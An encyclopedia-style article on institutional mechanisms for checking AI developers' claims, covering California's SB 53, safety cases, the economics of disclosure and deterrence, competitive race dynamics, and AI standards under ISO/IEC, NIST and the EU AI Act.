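# Institutional mechanisms for verifiable claims about AI development

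## What makes a claim about AI development verifiable

Institutional mechanisms for verifiable claims are the rules, bodies and practices that let outsiders check what developers of artificial intelligence (AI) say about their own work, and that deter false statements. They include technical standards, disclosure laws, outside audits, government inspectors, incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers. They are needed because AI companies know far more about their products than anyone else does. A company can write that it tested a model for dangerous abilities, found the risk acceptable and followed its own safety rules, but the test logs stay on its servers, and nearly everyone who knows what happened works for the company.

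Other people still have to act on such statements. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has listed some of the questions they face. A user with sensitive documents to translate wants to know whether a system will keep them private. A regulator looking into a self-driving car accident has to trace the steps that led to it. A developer wants to know whether its competitors will follow good practice or cut corners to get ahead. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, expected better assessments of developers to inform investment decisions, employees' choices and legal action.

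Much of the concern centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as large, and must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human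 oversight, or escaping control. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, often called a system card or model card.

Frameworks of this kind existed before the law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that METR introduced the idea in 2023, that the first pilot began that September, and that twelve examples existed by the time of the review. Developers have therefore published plenty of claims, but California's lawmakers found that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent and too thin to protect the public.

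### Falsifiable statements

The term "verifiable claim" comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes published in April 2020. The report defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. It sets aside another meaning of "verification" in computer science, mathematical proof that a program has some property. Its standard does not require certainty and is closer to a court's or an accountant's, in which evidence makes a statement more or less believable.

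*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* responded to the ethics principles that more than 80 AI organisations had already published. None of the principles were binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. The paper notes that air passengers trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions surrounding an aircraft manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety.

Nothing could refute the principle "we put safety first", since a company that released a risky model could always argue that waiting would have been riskier. If a company instead says "our security staff spent six weeks trying to make this model write working attack code, and failed", the staff's records would confirm or refute the claim, but only insiders can read them. Anyone with a web browser can check the claim "our frontier AI framework is on our website".

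The statement that everyone can check is also the least informative about whether the model is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a tension between how verifiable a claim is and how general it is. A score on one safety test is easier to verify than safety as a whole, which is what the public cares about. Brundage and colleagues give examples of developers' claims that range from a promise to follow specified rules on data use to a promise to act in society's interests. They think even the vague promises have some value, because a developer that publishes a principle has conceded that its behaviour can fairly be judged by that principle.

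### Institutions, software and hardware

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims" (2020) sorts the tools for checking claims into three groups. Software mechanisms produce evidence about a particular AI system. They include logs of how the developer built and used it and methods for explaining its outputs. Hardware mechanisms concern the physical computers, and include precise accounting of computing power and chips that isolate sensitive data. Institutional mechanisms act on people, and the paper calls them foundational because people are ultimately responsible for what gets built.

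In practice the groups depend on one another. An institution such as an auditor might compare the computing power a company owns with the amount it reported using on a project. A large surplus could indicate unreported work. The auditor needs good hardware accounting to notice the surplus, and the accounting is of little use unless someone outside the company is entitled to see it.

Brundage and colleagues identify four functions of institutional mechanisms. They clarify an organisation's goals and values, as a code of conduct does when it lists concrete standards of behaviour. They make development more transparent, as do the impact assessments at the centre of the Canadian government's rules on automated decisions. They create incentives, whether through a company's own legal structure or through penalties such as those in the European Union's data protection law. Finally, they help developers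 exchange information, so that each can show the others that it is keeping to shared norms. This last function needs careful rules about what competitors can share, because swapping commercially sensitive plans may breach antitrust law.

The authors also warn that the ability to verify claims would not be enough to make developers behave responsibly. Some important claims cannot be verified. Others may go unchecked because customers care about other things, such as convenience, and the authors do not think customers should bear the burden of checking. Even after someone has shown a claim to be false, the people it harmed may lack the power to force a correction. The authors therefore want oversight agencies and standards organisations to align developers' incentives with the public interest, and they expect regulation to be necessary. Avin and colleagues add that their own mechanisms mostly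 leave aside developers' motives, which people also consider when deciding whom to trust.

### One claim taken apart

A frontier developer might write in a transparency report, "Before release we tested this model for help with cyberattacks, and our safeguards keep the risk below our published threshold." One way to work out how to check this statement is to separate it into claims, arguments and evidence, a method that the aviation, nuclear and defence industries already rely on. A claim is an assertion about a system. Evidence is the material that supports it, such as test results or design documents. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the part that writers most easily leave out. Large claims break down into smaller ones, and any claim without support is an assumption.

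| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered the ways an attacker would use the model | The test tasks resemble the hard steps of realistic attacks | Attack scenarios, task descriptions, expert reviews |
| The tests measured the model's full ability | Testers gave the model the tools and the number of attempts that an attacker would have | Test logs and settings, repeat tests by others |
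| The safeguards work | Skilled people tried to get round them and rarely succeeded, and real attackers will do no better | Records of those attempts, monitoring after release |
| The remaining risk is below the threshold | The developer fixed the threshold beforehand and compared a risk estimate with it | The published framework, the estimate and its assumptions |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, contains a worked outline for cyberattacks. The outline starts from models of how harm could happen, derives test tasks that stand in for real attacks, specifies the test conditions and links these steps to the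 results. It covers only the argument that a model is unable to do serious harm, so a developer whose model can do such harm, and who relies on safeguards, has more to prove.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds a requirement that the sample claim only partly meets. A safety case must address outcomes by arguing that the system is safe enough, and using state-of-the-art tests does not establish that. "We tested this model" describes a process, so a company could truthfully write it even if thorough testing had produced alarming results.

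In some industries, a regulator reads the safety case and withholds a certificate until it is satisfied with the argument. Frontier AI has not yet reached this standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company's reason was that each new level of AI capability brings new complexity, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

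The word "threshold" needs the most care. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with SB 53, has three tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the top tier if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. These tiers measure what a model can do. Safeguards make that ability harder to misuse without removing it, so "our safeguards keep the risk below our threshold" must refer to a separate threshold for the risk that remains. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model while that risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but the framework's section on accepting risk gives no figure for them.

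The company also sets the threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, an older set of internal safety rules, after its Astra model came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. It counts in the system's favour that OpenAI published an unwelcome result from its own test, but OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the assessment and judged the safeguards.

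### Six verification gaps

Someone outside the company who tried to check the sample claim could fail for any of six reasons. Each reason is a verification gap with a mechanism meant to address it.

1. The claim is too vague to test. When OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier, it makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That may be sensible, but it is very hard to prove wrong. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found the same trouble in the reports on models of that time. OpenAI argued that its models were not good enough at professional-level hacking puzzles to be dangerous. One of its systems solved 70% of them, and OpenAI had not stated what score would have changed its mind. Standards, which are agreed written specifications, are meant to give such a claim a test that it can fail.

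2. The developer withholds the evidence. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* makes the general case for publication: *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) lists public trust and outside scrutiny of test methods among its benefits. Details of method can decide the result. Stein-Perlman describes cyber tests on which Meta's model had scored 5%; when other researchers ran them again with better technique, the score on one set rose to 100%. A reader who sees only the first number has no means of guessing the second. Disclosure requirements address this gap.

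3. The evidence cannot safely be public. A complete record of the cyber tests might include working attacks and the tricks that defeated the safeguards. SB 53 therefore lets developers black out material to protect cybersecurity, public safety, national security or trade secrets. A third-party audit lets an outside body examine the material in confidence and publish its conclusions.

4. The checker depends on the checked. If the developer picks the auditor, pays the bill and controls access to the model, a harsh verdict may cost the auditor its next contract. Accreditation and rules about who pays are attempts to protect its independence.

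5. Failures stay hidden. Suppose a criminal gets past the safeguards a month after release, or an employee knows that the testers ran out of time. The sample claim stands until somebody speaks, and the company's reputation gives it a reason to keep quiet. Incident reporting duties cover the first case, and legal protection for employees and outside researchers covers the second.

6. A false claim costs nothing. Exposure changes little if customers stay and no authority can act. California now forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Oversight agencies with powers to inspect and punish raise the price of a false claim, while insurance, government purchasing and liability protection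 can reward a verified one.

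## When developers have reason to tell the truth

A developer that spends three extra months testing a model pays for the work, and its competitors may release first. The extra testing makes business sense only if somebody rewards it, and nobody can do that if outsiders can't tell careful developers from careless ones. Economists have studied this problem in ordinary markets for decades, and their answers explain what the mechanisms for checking AI developers' claims can and cannot do.

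### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) begins with used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The cars left on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs too.

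Akerlof constructed an example in which this process destroys the whole market. In dollar terms, owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of $1,000, only people who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody buys. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the best of those cars withdraw them, and the average car left is worth about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

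In such a market, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. A careful AI developer slightly improves the reputation of AI, which also helps its careless competitors, but it bears the whole cost of being careful. The damage from dishonesty also spreads. Akerlof counted both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that cheats drive out. Avin and colleagues similarly worry that if people cannot link trust to trustworthy conduct, they may lose trust in AI systems generally and give up the benefits of the good ones.

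The comparison with cars has limits. Customers can judge within minutes whether a model writes good code, so the market for useful models survives. Developers will probably spend less, however, on qualities that customers cannot see. Many of the people at risk are also not customers. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, and even perfectly informed customers might not pay to protect it. Safety claims therefore need to reach regulators, courts and insurers as well as customers.

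### Why silence should give a company away

The obvious solution for a careful developer is to prove that it was careful. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that under certain conditions even careless sellers would reveal the truth. Economists call this the unravelling argument because the best sellers disclose first and the others follow in order of quality.

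Suppose 100 developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can publish its true score or say nothing. If all of them are silent, the public assumes each has the average score of 50. Every developer above 50 would do better by publishing, so it publishes. The silent developers now average 25, and the public lowers its assumption to match. Those between 25 and 50 then publish too, which lowers the average of the silent developers to 12.5. After seven rounds, only developers with scores below 1 still benefit from silence.

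The same reasoning applies to vague statements. Grossman imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Milgrom noted that a buyer might infer that a product that "meets or exceeds" a standard does not exceed it by much. By that logic, if a developer reports only that a risk is "below our threshold", readers should assume that the risk is just below it.

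Milgrom proves, without reasoning in rounds, that no seller gains by staying silent. Publishing is free, so no seller accepts less than its true quality is worth. Buyers who understand the situation are right on average, so sellers as a group earn exactly what their quality is worth. One seller could earn more than its quality is worth only if another earned less, so none does.

The result does not depend on competition. Grossman gave his seller a monopoly and no repeat customers, precisely to make hiding as tempting as possible, and the seller still disclosed. He also assumed that sellers do not lie, because he wanted to know what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against fraud. If the argument held in full, the answer would be nothing, and regulators could punish lies and leave the rest to readers. It needs all of the following premises:

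- The developer has the evidence, and everyone knows that it does.
- Publishing the evidence costs nothing.
- Readers can check what the developer publishes.
- Readers treat silence and vagueness as bad news.
- All readers agree about which results are good.

### How the argument fails

Publishing usually has downsides for a developer. Staff have to prepare the material, competitors may learn from it, and lawyers may use it in court. Suppose these downsides are equivalent to losing 10 points in the example above. A developer with a score of 20 would then end up with 10 if it published. If everyone below 20 stays silent, the silent developers also average 10, so that developer gains nothing by publishing, and a fifth of developers stay silent. If the loss is 30 points, three fifths stay silent, and if it is 50, nobody publishes.

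Costs cannot explain every decision to withhold information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would not affect their firm's future earnings if disclosed. One answer, which *Certification Design with Common Values* credits to Dye, is that some sellers do not know their own quality, so those with bad news can be mistaken for those with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, so buyers cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one.

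A few developers without test results can make it worthwhile for many others to withhold theirs. Suppose 25 of the 100 developers never ran the tests, and their scores would average 50. Of the 75 that did, the 25 with scores below 33 stay silent, and they average about 17. The whole silent group then averages 33, which is higher than any of the withheld scores, so those developers do better by staying silent than by publishing. Even if only one developer in a hundred had no results, about 9% of the rest could benefit from silence. AI developers can plausibly lack a result because a test is new, expensive or hard to interpret. Requiring everyone to run a given test, or at least state whether they ran it, would remove much of the benefit of staying silent.

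Why a developer stays silent affects which remedy will work. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, modelled a manager who can disclose news to investors who have information of their own. The manager reveals only sufficiently good news. When the cost of disclosure is the obstacle, disclosure becomes more likely as the firm's shares become easier to trade. But easier trading can make disclosure less likely when investors are unsure whether the manager has any news. Similarly, a regulator that lowers the cost of publishing may achieve little if the problem is that outsiders don't know which tests a developer ran.

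Readers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver had to act either way. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. They withheld more when they expected receivers to judge silence generously, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. The game differs greatly from a company's decision about a safety report, but it suggests that people who hide bad results may be right to think it works. Readers of AI safety reports rarely get the feedback that might make them more sceptical, because withheld results seldom become public.

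A few trusting readers can allow the worst developers to hide their scores. If one reader in five assumes that a silent developer is average, and the other four reason perfectly, developers with scores below about 17 will stay silent. Their scores will average about 8, but readers will, on average, credit them with about 17. Milgrom also considered buyers who can absorb only a few of a seller's many pieces of data. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and a sceptical buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst result reported. A reader of a transparency report with ten good test results would likewise have to assume that any test the report omits went no better than the worst of the ten.

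Voluntary disclosure can be far from complete. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced hygiene grades from A to D that restaurants could choose whether to post. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that restaurants disclosed their grades online after only 58% of the inspections that followed. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less, but among those with an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones. They think part of the best explanation is "countersignalling", in which a restaurant shows confidence by not advertising its grade. A well-regarded AI developer might stay silent for the same reason, so readers would sometimes be wrong to assume that a silent developer has something to hide.

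Outsiders would also misread a developer's silence if they disagreed about what counts as good news. Grossman assumed that all buyers rank products in the same order. A high score on a hacking test may please a customer who wants a capable security tool but alarm a regulator. A developer that withholds the score could be hiding weakness from the customer or danger from the regulator, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

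The argument applies only to statements that someone can check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Every doctor can say that, so patients learn nothing from it and are back in the market for lemons. Grossman's partial substitute is a guarantee. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can see when it breaks down, so the maker can guarantee it against breakdowns. A developer could similarly promise to pay for specified harms from its model. Such a promise is worth less for rare disasters, because years may pass before one occurs and the damage may exceed everything the company owns.

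### When a false claim pays

Grossman and Milgrom both ruled out lying. In practice, a developer that expects to profit from a lie may tell one, so somebody has to make lying unprofitable. In the simplest account, a false claim pays when

gain > probability of detection × penalty.

The gain is how much more the developer earns by making the false claim than by telling the truth. The penalty includes fines, damages and lost business. Suppose a false safety claim lets a company release a model early and earn an extra $200 million. If the company has a 5% chance of paying a $1 billion penalty, the expected penalty is $50 million, and the lie is worth $150 million on average. To remove the profit, the authorities would have to raise either the probability to 20% or the penalty to $4 billion. If the company also lost the $200 million when it was caught, a probability of about 17% would be enough.

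"Detection" here means that someone discovers the claim is false, proves it, and persuades an authority or a court to act. If the chances of these steps are one in two, one in two and one in five, the combined chance is 5%. An audit that raised the chance of discovery to nine in ten would lift the combined chance only to 9%, and lying would still be profitable. If the authority also acted in four cases out of five, the combined chance would rise to 36% and the expected penalty to $360 million. The mechanisms therefore work better together than their separate effects would suggest. Avin and colleagues make this point about auditing, which they say can add to trust only if a failed audit has meaningful consequences.

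| Mechanism | What it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Chance of proof | A stated pass mark makes it clearer when a claim is false |
| Disclosure duties | Chance of discovery | More people can compare the claim with the evidence |
| Third-party audits | Chance of discovery | An outsider sees evidence that the public cannot |
| Accreditation of auditors | Chance of discovery | Auditors have less reason to overlook problems |
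| Oversight agencies | Chance of action, size of penalty | Someone has the power and the duty to respond |
| Incident reports | Chance of discovery | Failures after release contradict earlier claims |
| Protection for employees and researchers | Chances of discovery and proof | People with direct knowledge can speak |
| Insurance, procurement and liability protection | Gain from lying | Verified honesty earns more |

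Rewards can deter lying, as penalties do. If government buyers offered $150 million of extra business to developers with verified claims, a developer that could qualify would gain that much more by telling the truth. Its gain from lying would fall from $200 million to $50 million, which is no more than the original expected penalty. The reward would not deter a developer whose model is unsafe, because that developer could not win the business by telling the truth.

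Large penalties have limits and side effects. Statutes cap fines, and no company can pay more than it has. A company may also underestimate its chance of exposure, and a manager who expects to leave before the truth comes out may not care. Heavy penalties can also make honest developers vaguer. Suppose a company is 90% sure of a precise claim about its safeguards and would face a 20% chance of a $1 billion penalty if the claim were false. The expected penalty for making the claim is $20 million, which the company can avoid by saying something too vague to refute. Unless readers punish vagueness, the company's lawyers will prefer the vague version. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that problem, but it also gives a dishonest company a defence.

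### Whether rivals would slow down

How much a developer loses by being careful also depends on its rivals. Brundage and colleagues argue that unverifiable claims could start or worsen a "race to the bottom", in which developers sacrifice safety, security or privacy for a competitive edge. If each developer could confirm that the others were taking precautions, it would have less reason to abandon its own. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that doubt about rivals drives the race, and developers might race even if they knew everything about one another.

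A simple game shows the difference. Two developers each choose to be careful or to rush, and the numbers represent how much one of them values each outcome.

| Outcome for one developer | Doubt drives the race | The prize drives the race |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 4 | 4 |
| It rushes while its rival is careful | 3 | 5 |
| Both rush | 2 | 2 |
| It is careful while its rival rushes | 0 | 0 |

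When developers race because they doubt each other, each would rather be careful as long as the other is. But a developer will still rush if it thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that its rival will be careful, because it would lose so much by being the only careful one. Two developers that both want to slow down may therefore race because neither trusts the other. Reliable evidence of each other's precautions would let them stop racing.

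When developers race because they want the prize, each does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. A developer that learns its rival is being careful sees a chance to win. Both would rather be careful together than rush together, but information alone is not enough to make them both careful.

Brundage and colleagues' discussion of arms control contains evidence of both problems. States that suspect others of secretly building a banned weapon have a reason to build it too, and Brundage and colleagues say many governments genuinely wanted to restrain submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas but failed to cooperate in wartime. States may also cheat because they expect an advantage from it. The conditions they give for successful arms control therefore include more than a way to check compliance. There must also be clear lines between what is banned and what is allowed, few countries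 whose agreement is needed, and a weapon whose horror outweighs its military value. This last condition concerns what a state stands to gain from the weapon, which inspections do not change.

It is unclear which column describes frontier AI, and different developers may be in different ones. A company has a strong reason to rush, even against a careful rival, if it expects the first to reach some capability to take most of the market, or if it would bear only a small part of the damage from an accident. One such company could lead others to rush too, including those that would have been careful if all their rivals were. Checking can backfire if evidence about a rival's precautions also reveals its progress, because a developer that learns it is slightly behind may hurry to catch up.

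Verification still helps when the prize is large, because developers can make their restraint conditional. If they expect to compete for years, each can promise to be careful for as long as the other is. A developer that rushes then gains one point now but loses two in every later round, which is not worthwhile unless it cares very little about the future. This arrangement works only if each can see when the other rushes, and it fails if a single win could end the competition. Sharing reports of failures is a smaller version of the same problem. Avin and colleagues point out that a developer harms its reputation by disclosing its own incidents, and has even less reason to disclose them if it cannot trust competitors to do the same.

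An outside authority can penalise companies under one government for rushing, but rival states have no such authority over them. In the game where the prize drives the race, an expected penalty of more than two points makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. If the authority catches only half of those who rush, the actual penalty has to exceed four points.

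## Standards that give a claim a test it can fail

Nobody can disprove a claim like "our model is safe" or "we tested it thoroughly" until someone defines what counts as unsafe or as poor testing. A standard can set those definitions for a product, a process or an organisation.

Suppose a developer says that its safeguards stop people from using a model to write attack code. A standard could make this testable by requiring the safeguards to fail in fewer than 1% of attempts. If a tester tries 100 times and never gets through, that is weak evidence that the safeguards meet the standard, because safeguards that fail 1% of the time would pass about 37% of such tests. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 attempts without getting through once. The standard also has to specify who makes the attempts, with what tools and for how long, because a professional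 hacker with a week to spend will get further than an inexperienced tester. Even 299 failed attempts are little evidence of how the safeguards would perform against an attack the tester never thought of.

### Types of standard

The 1% limit in this example is a performance standard, and the rules about testers, tools and numbers of attempts form a test-method standard. A management-system standard applies to the organisation instead of the product. It might require a company to assess the risks of every model before release and record the assessment.

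| Type | Question | A claim it could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system standard | Does the organisation have a working process? | "We assess the risks of every model before release" |
| Performance standard | Does the system reach a stated level? | "Our safeguards fail in fewer than 1% of attempts" |
| Test-method standard | How should people measure that level? | "We ran this test in the agreed way" |

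A pass mark means little unless testers agree on a method, because the same model can pass in one laboratory and fail in another that uses better testing techniques. Meta's model could have done this on the cyber tests that Stein-Perlman described.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is not itself a standard, although a test-method standard may require its use, and its scores are neither good nor bad until somebody sets a pass mark. Companies can ignore a standard unless a law or contract requires it, whereas a law binds everyone it covers. A code of practice sets out how companies can comply with a particular law, and they choose whether to sign it.

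Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that something meets a standard or a legal requirement. A company can assess itself, be assessed by a customer, or hire an independent certification body. A company's claim that it meets a standard may therefore mean that outsiders spent weeks reviewing its records or that an employee filled in a form.

### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42, to which national standards bodies send experts. The committee has published more than 20 AI standards, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard from 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, ISO/IEC 42005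 covers assessments of an AI system's effects on people and society, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. None of these four standards sets a maximum level of risk for a model.

In Europe, two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are mainly responsible for developing AI standards. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 under development. The published standards include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists.

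The main contribution of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, is its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which organises AI risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary. It has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it, so a developer's claim to follow it is very hard to refute.

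The framework is also changing. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision was still under way in late October 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A developer that claims to follow the framework should therefore name the version.

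NIST released more specific guidance in December 2025, a preliminary draft on managing the cybersecurity risks of AI, according to the National Law Review. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's priorities, which included spreading the use of AI in the US economy, competing with China and protecting American AI from adversaries, but did not include setting a pass mark for frontier models.

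### The European route

The EU gives some standards a legal effect that NIST's framework lacks. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or the police use in law enforcement. The Act says in general terms what providers must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman describe the steps:

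1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that identifies the legal requirements to cover. It made its first AI request in 2023, before the Act became law, and replaced it in 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

2. JTC 21 writes the drafts. Commission officials attend its meetings and explain the law, but they do not vote or write the text.

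3. National standards bodies and other interested parties comment on each draft during a public enquiry. A formal vote normally follows.

4. The Commission reviews the finished standard. Its checklist asks whether the wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.

5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Systems that meet the standard then benefit from a presumption of conformity.

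6. The European Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard falls short of the law, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

The presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof from the provider to the authorities. If a provider meets the standard, the authorities have to prove that it does not meet the corresponding legal requirement. *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers, so meeting a standard on logging creates no presumption about cybersecurity. Providers can also ignore the standards and rely on their own reading of the law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains, but they then have to defend that reading.

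If a company falsely says it meets a precise standard, the authorities can disprove the claim more easily than they could prove a breach of the Act's general wording. But if the standard is weak, a company can meet it with a poor system, and the presumption then makes the authorities' case harder than if the standard did not exist. The Commission's review therefore matters a great deal. The choice of assessor does too, because Article 43 of the Act lets providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, so a company's statement that it conforms may rest entirely on its own work.

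### What exists in late 2026

By late 2026, one standard, EN 18286, had completed the route. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the policies and procedures the provider uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems. The standard mainly concerns Article 17 of the Act, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October.

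The standards that apply more directly to AI systems are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, both went out for public enquiry in May 2026. *prEN 18282* offers objective criteria for deciding whether a particular security measure achieves its goal, the kind of test that vague claims lack. Its publication is planned for January 2027, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, should follow in May 2027.

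The standards are behind schedule. JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union's AI Act* reported in 2025 that the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of that year. The delay has already contributed to a change in the law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than lawmakers expected. Every rule was originally due to be in force by August 2027. The amended Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

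The drafts are also of little use for checking claims about frontier models. Article 40 allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission's FAQ says the current ones focus on high-risk systems. A frontier developer that wants to show it complies with the Act has to do so another way.

### The Code of Practice

Until a harmonised standard is available, Article 53 of the Act lets providers of general-purpose models rely on an approved code. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission has endorsed, fills this role. Following it gives a provider a recognised way to show compliance but does not create a presumption of conformity, so the burden of proof stays with the provider.

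The Code's commitments vary in how easily an outsider could show that a developer had broken them. Commitment 8, the subject of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), has three parts. Measure 8.1 requires a developer to allocate four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must describe the allocation in its safety framework, so an inspector could check whether anyone has been made the owner of, for example, the risk of cyberattacks. Measure 8.2 requires the developer to give the people with these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. An inspector could count the staff but might disagree with the company about what is appropriate. Measure 8.3 requires the developer to promote a healthy risk culture. A breach of this measure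 would be harder to show, because few companies would admit that their culture is unhealthy.

The Commission's report identifies Measure 8.1 as the measure most in need of clarification and supplies a detailed checklist. The checklist partly serves as a standard because it gives developers and inspectors the same things to look for.

A code can also differ from the law it is supposed to explain. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy they use to develop general-purpose models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempts providers in some circumstances, and the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026. If the complaint is right, a developer could truthfully say it follows the Code while breaking the Act.

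### "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001"

When a developer releases a new model and announces that the company is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the certificate is evidence that the company's system for managing AI meets the standard. It does not show that the model is safe, though many readers will take it that way.

To get the certificate, the developer had to show an outside certification body that it had a management system for AI. The standard requires, among other things, an AI policy, risk assessments, assessments of the effects on individuals and society, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. The auditors look at documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. If nobody follows the company's written procedure for assessing models, the auditors should notice, and the company can lose its certificate. So the certificate is evidence against one kind of empty claim,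 where a company says it has a process but has only a policy document.

Certification under the standard does not show how dangerous a new model is, because companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. One developer might refuse to release a model if its safeguards fail in more than 1% of tests, while another might accept failures in up to 20%. Both might write down their limit, run the tests, record the results and have a manager sign the decision. Both can then be certified, although the second developer's safeguards may fail 20 times as often.

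The certificate may not cover the work in question. Every certificate has a scope, which might include the company's commercial services but leave out its research division, where staff train and test new models before release. The auditors may also have visited before the model existed. To use the certificate as evidence about this model, an outsider would need to see the scope, the dates of the audit, the company's risk criteria and the records for the model. The last two are usually confidential.

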